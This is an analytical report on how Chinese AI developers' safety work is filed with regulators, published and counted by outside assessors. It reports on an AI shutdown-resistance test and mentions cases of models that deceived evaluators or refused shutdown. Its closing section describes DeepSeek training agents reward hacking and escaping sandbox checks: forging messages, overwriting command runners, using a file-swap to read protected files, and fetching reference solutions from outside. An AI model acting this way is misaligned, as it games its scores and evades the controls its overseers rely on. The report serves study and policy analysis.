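# Are Chinese AI Developers' Safety Practices Undercounted? Confidential Filings and Chinese-Language Disclosures

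## The claim that Chinese safety work is undercounted

Research groups and advocacy organisations outside China regularly publish comparisons of how AI companies handle the risks of their own systems. The comparisons rely mostly on public documents, and Chinese developers tend to rank near the bottom. They may rank low partly because some of their safety work isn't counted. Chinese companies report some of it to a regulator that keeps it confidential and publish some only in Chinese, so an assessor who works from English-language company pages could miss it. It is harder to say how much work is missed. This matters because Chinese models have spread well beyond China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes the freely downloadable ones as now unavoidable in global competition.

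The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, an F, with a score of 0.47 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found no published safety framework at DeepSeek and got no reply to its survey. Yet DeepSeek also offers its models to the Chinese public, and according to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, any model legally launched in China must first go through a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The filing includes a security assessment, in which the developer reports on its training data, its model's outputs and its safeguards. The CAC reviews the assessment, but nobody publishes it. If DeepSeek followed the rule, it has passed a state review of what is also called safety, despite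 its F in the Index.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies decide what to disclose, it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It has also made some allowance for China. Reviewers for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a short account of Chinese rules so that they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary publication. DeepSeek still received a failing grade despite these allowances.

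### The developers and their regulator

DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), and it releases its models for anyone to download. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, another Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models and video and speech generators. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs Doubao, a chatbot with a very large Chinese audience.

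The CAC, China's internet regulator, has led the government's work on AI controls. It receives and reviews the filings (*bei'an* in Chinese) of generative AI services. A national standards committee, TC260, writes the documents that specify how developers carry out the security assessment.

### Three explanations for a blank

An assessor may find no evidence that a developer has tested whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer may have reported a test only to a regulator, published one somewhere the assessor did not look, or never run one. A scorecard would show the same blank in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from elsewhere.

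If the regulator holds records of the safety work, other evidence of it should exist. The service should have completed a filing, and the filing rules should require that kind of work. The rules matter most because a regulator's files mostly contain what the regulator asks for. They are unlikely to include a bioweapons test that no rule required, unless the developer volunteered it. The developer should also be able to describe the work privately when an investor, an auditor or a large customer asks. If a new law forced publication, reports dated before the law would appear.

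Overlooked publication is easier to check, since the documents exist and a patient reader of Chinese can find them in technical reports, on company websites or in posts on Chinese platforms. If a bilingual search for the same items at the same companies fills only a few of the blanks, language explains only a few of them. Timing can have the same effect as language. On the evening of 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a summary of a risk-management policy in the transparency section of its website. The next day the file had gone, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, which worked from copies that social media users had saved. On that account, an assessor who arrived after the removal and checked only the website would have recorded a blank. (None of this bears on the F, for which the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.)

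If nobody did the work, a search in either language will find nothing, and the developer will have nothing to show in private. The released model may also behave as though no one had looked for the problem, but this is weak evidence. A model can fail a test that its developer ran and then ignored, or pass one that its developer never ran because it lacks the ability in question or picked up cautious habits from its training data. Missing work is a plausible explanation, at least for the most severe risks. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the evaluation of such risks as being at a much earlier stage in China than in the United States and Britain.

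A developer can also test a model without telling anyone, including the state. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests at nine Chinese developers (the six above plus Tencent, Baidu and StepFun) and acknowledged that companies with none could have tested privately. Unlike a filing, such testing would not appear in any register, so outsiders would learn of it only from the company or its staff.

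These explanations apply to individual pieces of work, and all of them may apply to the same company. It could have filed its tests for prohibited content with the CAC, published its research on model behaviour in Chinese, and never tested its models for bioweapons risk. Finding the first two would justify raising the company's marks for those items, but not assuming that it had also done the bioweapons testing.

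The absence of a published test result is some evidence that a company didn't run the test. It is fairly good evidence where companies normally publish their tests and benefit from doing so, but weaker where they answer to a state regulator and gain little from publishing in English. The careful version of the undercounting claim is that assessors give missing results the same weight for Chinese companies as for American ones. That can be true even if the amount of safety work they have missed is small.

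### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had to choose between the two when translating a May 2024 draft of China's national standard for generative AI services. The Chinese drafters' own English title uses the phrase "basic security requirements". CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), uses "safety" in the title instead because, in the translators' view, the draft mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. English readers would not expect from either word that the standard, by CSET's summary, is mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

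At least three kinds of work fit under *anquan*. One is content safety, which means preventing outputs that are illegal, politically prohibited, discriminatory or otherwise harmful to users. It can extend to questions about preserving Uyghur culture. China Media Project asked several chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for this purpose, and a set of sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard lists such efforts under "undermining national unity".

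Ordinary product security means protecting a system from attackers, as with any software. One threat in the draft standard is the injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Under the draft, providers are to monitor inputs for such attacks and assess the supply chain of their chips and software.

Frontier risk is the danger of severe harm from highly capable models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model for behaviour related to loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the group ran the model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps. It then told the model it was about to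 be shut down and checked whether it disabled the shutdown software.

A developer could do excellent work on the Uyghur question and still learn nothing about how its model would behave in the shutdown test. Its engineers control the answer to the Uyghur question by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse or give an approved reply, and putting a classifier in front of it. Reviewers then judge the text the model produces. The shutdown test concerns an action the model takes on a computer, and the accompanying text may be inoffensive. Similarly, a model that refuses every question on a prohibited list may still be capable of planning a cyberattack, because refusing does not remove the ability. Defences against injection attacks do not address these problems either. They protect the model from outsiders, while the shutdown test concerns what the model does of its own accord.

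Content safety and frontier safety overlap somewhat. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is a form of content safety that also lowers a frontier risk, and people who are good at writing hostile test questions for one purpose could write them for the other. Observers of Chinese policy also disagree about how far the official meaning of "safety" has shifted. China Media Project cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, for the view that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. Alex Colville, who writes for China Media Project, holds that political control still comes first.

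The disagreement affects how to read a December 2024 pledge in which seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made commitments on AI *anquan*. AI Frontiers notes that the text closely mirrors earlier promises about frontier risk by developers around the world. Colville points out that ten of the seventeen companies also contributed to the content-heavy national standard, and he considers the standard a better guide to what the signatories meant. His evidence is only suggestive, since a company can help write a rule on content and still mean something broader by a pledge. But the pledge cannot count as evidence of frontier-risk work either, because an assessor would need to know which risk a company tested for and how.

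### Safety frameworks and dangerous-capability evaluations

Outsiders who look for work on frontier risk mostly look for two things, and a company can have either without the other. The first is a safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Many companies promised such policies in the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024. The commitments encourage companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and to plan what they will do if a model crosses one (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A typical framework on the website of METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has sections on risk tiers, safety and security measures, evaluation standards, monitoring after release and who is responsible for what.

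DeepSeek's short-lived policy summary of December 2026 shows how the trigger works. The company names four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it compares a new model with models already on the market, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business outlet Yicai. A model weaker than the strongest downloadable one is at level L1, and DeepSeek may release it after the usual assessments. A model that equals or beats the strongest downloadable one but falls short of the frontier is at L2, which requires further analysis against red lines and approval by an internal ethics committee. A model that equals or beats the frontier is at L3. DeepSeek may release it for download only if the analysis shows an adequate margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company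 must document that margin internally. The record of the most consequential decision would therefore stay inside the company, and an outside assessor could read the policy without learning whether DeepSeek had applied it.

Outsiders also look for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would create a frontier risk. The Future of Life Institute gives cyber-offence, autonomous replication and influence operations as examples. Testers set the model tasks in the area, score its success and compare the result with a threshold or with what people can do unaided. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation, because too little effort produces a low score that is easy to mistake for safety. In a human uplift trial, which is more expensive, testers give the model to some participants but not others and measure how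 much further the first group gets.

DeepSeek's summary notes that a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. Fangcun's shutdown test mainly measures inclination, so even a good result would not show what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm.

### Open weights and hosted services

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. With a hosted service, users reach the model through the developer's app or programming interface, and the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore screen questions before they reach the model, block answers before they reach users, suspend abusive users and withdraw the model. The draft standard that CSET translated calls for several such measures, including keyword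 lists and classifiers on user input.

Downloaded weights don't include any of these outer filters. They do include whatever training has built into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but a user with some skill can train much of that away.

This limits what a filing can establish, because the CAC's procedure concerns a service for the public in mainland China. A hospital in Brazil that downloads the same model gets the effects of the training without the filters, so it can learn little about its own copy from the CAC's approval of the Chinese service. Someone who tests the downloaded weights without the outer filter may underestimate what the developer did, while someone who tests the app may attribute the filter's effects to the model. In its December summary, DeepSeek treats the two channels as separate risks, and it requires tests in all four areas, without the service's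 guardrails, for every model whose weights it plans to release.

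## What developers must file with Chinese regulators, and what outsiders can see

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, this covers nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public.

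The regulation gives little detail about what happens next. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise read Chinese policy documents and legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through a filing. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, and the procedure they described kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

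### From finished model to public chatbot

A company that has trained a model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot normally starts with the algorithm filing. The CAC designed this procedure, which dates from March 2022, for recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. The company submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The 2022 rules let providers file up to ten working days after launch, which suggests that the CAC first saw the procedure as a record of services already running. The lawyers described the filing as easy and largely a formality, and for many products it is the only step.

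A public chatbot also needs a generative AI filing, which is much harder to complete. The company sends the authorities its security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so that people outside the company can question the model before launch. If the regulator is not satisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, but nobody could name them.

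The filing then goes from the province to the CAC in Beijing. Some sources told Bit Wise that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents. Practice may differ between provinces. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the chatbot can launch and its name goes on a public list. According to one lawyer, a company can't really fail because it can always change the model and try again, though some may keep trying for a long time.

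Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a specialist in Chinese regulation, reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The test accounts and repeated rounds that Bit Wise describes fit Sheehan's reading better, at least for public chatbots. A simple registration would show an outside assessor only that a company had written a report. If Sheehan is right, a completed filing also shows that someone outside the company questioned the model and found its answers acceptable.

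Developers seem to stay in contact with the regulator after launch, much as other online platforms do, but the regulator may have less on record about later versions of the model. Article 17 covers changes to a filing. The national standard for the assessment, however, calls only for a company to have a system for organising a new in-house assessment after an important update, and includes no instruction to send the result to anyone. A company that retests its model with every release could therefore have many assessments that even the regulator has not seen.

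Services built on a model that has already been through the full filing can use a simpler process. For example, a travel company that adds a chat function by calling a filed model through its programming interface can register the function with the local cyberspace office. In a January 2025 notice, the CAC counted 105 such registrations for 2024. The simpler process reduces a workload that, according to one of the lawyers, the CAC was struggling to keep up with. It also means that many products can rely on one assessment. An assessor who finds a registration should look for the underlying model's filing, since most of the testing will be there.

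### Releases that need no filing

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer whose engineers work with a new model internally for six months before launch has nothing to file during that time. A service that only foreigners can use doesn't need a filing either, and Bit Wise suggests some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for a decision at home.

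The rules apply less clearly to products for business customers, because they do not define "the public" precisely. People in the industry told Bit Wise that regulators read the term broadly enough to include some products meant only for companies.

Publishing open weights does not appear to trigger the filing duty by itself. CSET's translation of the final national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." Downloadable weights are neither kind of interface, although the "etc." leaves regulators some room to include them. Many Chinese developers that release weights also run a public chatbot on the same model, so the model goes through a filing because of the chatbot. A developer that released only weights could argue that it did not have to file anything with the CAC.

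### What the security assessment measures

Two documents describe the assessment. TC260 released the first, TC260-003, in February 2024, and CSET published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The second, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard based on the first and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the government recommends the standard but does not require it. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies follow it anyway because regulators use it to judge whether a provider has met its binding duties under the Interim Measures. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard.

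The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of the state, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets. Seven concern individuals' rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

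Work on these risks begins before training. The developer takes a random sample from each source of data it plans to use and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning mainly that it falls under one of the first 29 risks. It checks again after collecting the data and filters all of it before training. It also keeps a list of keywords, and it writes three sets of test questions: one to see whether the model produces prohibited content, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should not refuse. The standard gives these figures:

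| Part of the assessment | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
| Model's answers checked for the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, once by hand and once by software | 90% acceptable |
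| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions that the model should not refuse cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass simply by making the model decline anything political. At least once a month, developers must update the questions on prohibited content and the questions that the model should refuse.

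Much of the rest is a check of paperwork. Assessors look for records of where data came from, licences, training for data labellers, complaint procedures and security audits of the developer's code. They interview the person responsible for intellectual property. They also look for records showing that the developer has tested for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and monitored user input for attacks. Under the 2024 document, a developer could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and at least three responsible people had to sign an in-house report. A model could miss some requirements as long as the report explained why and set out a plan to meet them.

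These figures do not all have the same force. The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass mark for the model's answers are in the standard's main text. The sample sizes, the keyword list and the other pass marks are in an appendix, and the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks both of the standard's appendices as informative. A developer that wants approval would have little reason to treat the appendix figures as optional. Still, CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's more stringent measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

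The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90 percent mark therefore applies to the model without the filters around it, though the standard does not make clear whether a refusal by an outer filter would count in the refusal tests. For open-weight models, some of what the assessment measures should carry over to a downloaded copy, at least until a user retrains it. A filing therefore gives a foreign user some evidence about the weights, but only for the risks on the list.

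### What a passing model has been tested for

Suppose the developer of a text-only chatbot writes the smallest question banks that the appendix allows. Terrorism is one of the 31 risks, so at least 50 of the 2,000 questions on prohibited content must deal with it. If all 50 ask for help making a nerve agent for an attack, assessors who draw 1,000 questions at random will get about 25 of them. A model that answers those with usable instructions and handles every other question correctly will score about 97.5 percent, above the pass mark of 90.

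The refusal test is stricter, but the same model would usually pass. At least 20 of the 500 questions in that bank must concern terrorism, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12. If the model answered all 12 and refused the other 288, its refusal rate would be 96 percent, above the required 95 percent. The pass marks apply to the whole sample, not to each risk separately.

Officials who saw those answers would almost certainly object, and the main text of the standard does require a model to refuse plainly extreme questions. Few real models would fail in such a lopsided way, but the example shows that an overall pass rate is a poor measure of one rare and severe kind of harm, even when the developer has chosen to ask about it. The developer doesn't have to ask about nerve agents at all, and could fill the terrorism category with requests for propaganda.

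Someone who knew only that this chatbot had passed could reasonably conclude that the developer had screened the training data and collected thousands of test questions. They could also conclude that the model had avoided prohibited content in at least nine out of ten answers, and had refused most of what it should refuse without refusing everything sensitive. This is substantial work, and a scorecard that mainly covers frontier-risk testing would leave most of it out.

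The same person would know almost nothing about what the model could do if someone set out to misuse it. The assessment includes no human uplift trial. Assessors do not give the model tools and ask it to break into a computer network, retrain it to see what it can do once it stops refusing, or check whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under test. The question banks cover text, images, audio and video, with no obvious place for an agent's actions, like those in Fangcun's shutdown test.

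### Whether any filing duty covers frontier risk

Under the general provisions of the Chinese standard TC260-003, providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They must be cautious about systems that may deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, and focus on the risk that someone uses generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. American companies' safety frameworks cover similar risks.

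However, the filing does not have to address this passage, which is in Chapter 4 of the document. Under Chapter 9, the assessment must cover Chapters 5 to 8, with a separate result for every provision in them. A developer could therefore complete the whole report without mentioning biological weapons or self-replication. Chapter 4 also contains no test or threshold for these risks. Developers are asked to pay attention to them, which they can do without leaving any record.

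The 2025 standard has no counterpart to the passage in TC260-003. It also drops the rule that anyone building a service on another company's foundation model must choose one that its developer has filed, and the instruction to submit the assessment report with the filing. The drafters did not explain these changes. They may have thought that a national standard should contain only requirements an assessor can check, which would exclude a general call for attention. The new standard doesn't name TC260-003 as a document it replaces, so the older passage may still formally stand. That would change little, because the passage never governed the assessment report.

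The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, no binding national regulation or standard in China, and no recommended standard, explicitly addressed frontier risk or defined a way to assess it. This is slightly overstated, because TC260-003, which the Institute counts as a voluntary standard, names several frontier risks. The Institute is right that no assessment process is defined, and its finding holds for the standard now in force.

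Local rules do not fill the gap. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation calls for advance assessment of high-risk AI but does not specify which risks to assess, and it does not apply to Z.ai in Beijing or DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible high-risk capabilities of large models. However, its evaluation requirements cover only cyberattacks, and as a draft it is not binding. A recommended national standard on testing the alignment of large models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend, was also under review.

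The most explicit official language on frontier risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a series of guidance documents. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. It covers the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and says developers should regularly test whether their models could escape human control. The Institute took it as a sign that the government intends to write national standards on frontier risk soon.

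TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, after the Institute had stopped collecting evidence. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, and updated the classification of risks and the technical and governance measures for dealing with them. A foreign ministry spokesman described the measures as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). If so, the framework does not require developers to report anything new in their filings.

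*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that version 3.0 treats AI agents and robots as separate categories of risk, grades risks on five levels and discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. An appendix on agents proposes giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve its high-risk actions. The framework's list of risks also includes supply cutoffs caused by foreign export controls and threats to state ideology, so loss of control is one concern within a very broad idea of *anquan*.

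The framework could eventually affect filings. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape industry rules, and companies follow those rules when they grade their own risks. A future version of GB/T 45654 could include a loss-of-control test, and the CAC could then expect one in every filing. Such a change may be slow, though. TC260-003 took twenty months to become a national standard in force, and its passage on long-term risks was dropped in the process.

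No filing rule in force requires developers to report work on frontier risk, so any such work in the CAC's files is probably there because a developer volunteered it. Officials could investigate such risks themselves, since whoever uses the test accounts can ask anything, including how to make a weapon. But there is no official account of what they ask, and everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content is the top priority.

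### What the public can see

The CAC publishes the names of generative AI services that have completed a filing. Provincial offices announce new ones as they come, often on WeChat, a Chinese messaging platform, and the CAC periodically compiles them into a national list. That list had 190 entries in August 2024 and 302 by the end of the year. Each entry gives the service, the company and the filing number, but not the assessment, the scores or the number of rounds the company needed.

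The list contains only successful filings, so it is hard to tell how demanding the process is. The Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that about 45 percent of them had completed a filing. The regulator did not necessarily stop the rest. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public, and other developers may not have applied yet or may have been between rounds.

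Algorithm filings appear on a public website separate from the generative AI list. The site includes a description of each algorithm, which the company writes for publication. One model can appear more than once. Baidu, for instance, filed its ERNIE model as a "service provider" for its consumer app and website and as "technology support" for its business products. The number of entries therefore does not equal the number of models or rounds of testing.

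Users can learn a little more from the service itself. Under the 2025 standard, a provider must describe on its website or in its user agreement the service's suitable uses, its limitations, the personal information it collects and, in summary, the models and algorithms it uses. It must also announce that it may suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content. These disclosures do not include test results, so an assessor looking for an evaluation could find none even if the provider met every requirement.

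Outsiders depend on people who have been through the review to learn how it works. The lawyers' accounts come from direct experience, but only a few lawyers spoke, all in the first half of 2024, and nobody has published a transcript of an official test. Some companies also describe their own filings in the documents they issue before listing on a stock exchange. The accounts agree that the regulator gets access to the model before launch and that the company keeps working on it until the regulator is satisfied.

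### Why the assessments stay confidential

Chinese law requires part of this secrecy. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, institutions and staff who take part in security assessments or inspections must keep confidential any state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they learn through this work. An official who leaked a developer's training methods would break this rule, as would an outside agency that leaked them after testing a model for the CAC.

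Article 19 places no such duty on the developer. The Interim Measures do not classify the assessment report as secret or forbid a company to publish its own results, and neither TC260-003 nor the 2025 standard contains a rule on the subject. Officials therefore have a legal basis for their silence, at least for the protected kinds of information, but the companies' silence seems to be more a matter of custom. Regulators could also have told companies privately not to publish, which would leave no public trace.

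Companies have understandable reasons to keep most of the file confidential. A published keyword list would show users which words to avoid and reveal what the state does not want people to discuss. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. These reasons apply much less to a summary. A developer could report that its model refused 97 percent of a set of dangerous chemistry questions without publishing the questions, and American companies regularly publish results of this kind.

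As far as the written rules go, a developer that had run a bioweapons test could publish the result whether or not it had also sent it to the CAC. This weakens the version of the undercounting claim that relies on filings being confidential. If Chinese law sealed everything in a filing, the absence of a published result would be little evidence of whether a developer had run the test. Most developers have evidently either not thought such results worth publishing or had none to publish.

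### Confidential reports in Europe and the United States

Western regulators also receive safety reports that the public doesn't see. Developers of the most capable models can sign a Code of Practice as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send a report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before they put it on the market. The Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what they receive. An assessor who relies on public documents may therefore miss work by American or French companies too, and the size of any Chinese undercount depends on how much more is missing on the Chinese side.

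The European reports differ from the Chinese ones mainly in content. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code's examples include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and human uplift studies. Signatories must also publish a summary of the report where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but they may leave out sensitive commercial details. The public sees less than the AI Office does, but it can usually learn that an evaluation took place and roughly what the results were.

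By contrast, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law's main duties, including this one, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits.

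Under California's SB 53, companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public records requests, so nobody outside the government can read them. The summaries cover the period before launch, when a developer may already be using a powerful model to write its software and run its experiments. A Chinese developer that discovered dangerous behaviour in a model it used only in-house would have no generative AI filing in which to report it.

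## What Chinese developers publish, and in which language

The leading Chinese developers generally write their technical reports in English, so an assessor looking for their safety work can read these reports without knowing Chinese. A technical report explains how a developer built and trained a model and how the model scored on benchmarks. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which came out in September, are both in English and on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. So are Z.ai's report on GLM-5 and the 2025 reports on Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, MiniMax-M1 and ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* is also in English.

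English is the natural choice for a company that wants engineers everywhere to download its model. Those engineers mostly want to know how capable, fast and cheap the model is, and the reports cover all three at length.

### What the reports cover

The report on V4.1-Flash is mainly about cost. DeepSeek explains how it reduced the memory the model needs for long texts, how it trained the model on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or images), and how the model performed on tests of reasoning, coding and office work. The table of contents has no heading on safety. The report could mention safety under another heading, but it would probably give results from a bioweapons or cyberattack evaluation their own.

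DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on standard tests of agents and reasons about as well as the best downloadable models. Those results would probably have put it at L2 under DeepSeek's withdrawn December policy, which required a risk analysis at that level. But the model came out before the policy, so no published DeepSeek rule required one at the time. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. This is mildly reassuring about weapons, though general scientific tasks are a poor substitute for a weapons test.

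In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute similarly found no biological or chemical risk evaluation for Z.ai's GLM-5, even though the model's report is available in English. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes a survey of what developers of popular downloadable models report about technical safeguards. Its entry for GLM-4.5, an older Z.ai model, is "No Mention" throughout. The entries for EXAONE-Deep, from the South Korean company LG, and for two image and video models from Stability AI in London are the same, so leaving safety out of technical reports is evidently not unique to Chinese developers.

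Translation would not fill these gaps, because there is nothing to translate. A developer could reserve its safety results for a separate document in Chinese, but it would be odd to pay for a difficult evaluation and then leave the results out of the report that most of the model's technical users read.

### Four practices from autumn 2026

A company may describe its safety work outside its technical reports. *AI Safety in China*, an English newsletter by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, provides useful cases. Between 10 September and 29 October 2026, its headlines referred to four practices at Chinese developers: the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's handling of reward hacking, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi.

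Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights at first. The same day, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quoted the company's English post on X, which presented the model as a help to defenders. In it, Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Such a delay gives maintainers some time to fix their software before the weights come out and attackers can run a copy without filters. English readers could also read Z.ai's blog post. Its opening, quoted in Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3*, is about how the company improved the model's performance.

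Moonshot went further by changing the model itself. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used later in training, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these measures.

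This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, published with numbers and a comparison model, and an assessor should count it as work on frontier risk. The effect was modest: the restricted model left about twice as much of the test unsolved but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores. For an open-weight model, the method has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't give the model knowledge it never had. However, a user could still train the model on the missing data.

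Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's December policy, this rule depends on what is already on the market, so the permitted level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Moonshot made its announcement a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware. The company must have started filtering the data well before that, so it was not simply reacting to the published draft, although it may have known that a proposal was coming.

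### DeepSeek's account of agents that cheat

The item on DeepSeek appears to concern *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a paper on computing infrastructure by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026). DeepSeek trains its agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. An agent that gets a high score without doing the task is reward hacking. The agents practise inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that each hold the files and tools for a task. One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

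The agents found many ways to cheat. Some searched the system's logs for leftover answers or sent forged messages through its internal communication channels. Others tried to get around checks by overwriting the program that runs commands. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and channels, one agent tried an obscure command that swaps the contents of two files, which would have let it read a protected file through another. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Agents also looked beyond the sandbox, scanning the network for copies of reference solutions and fetching code from GitHub through a service meant for installing software packages.

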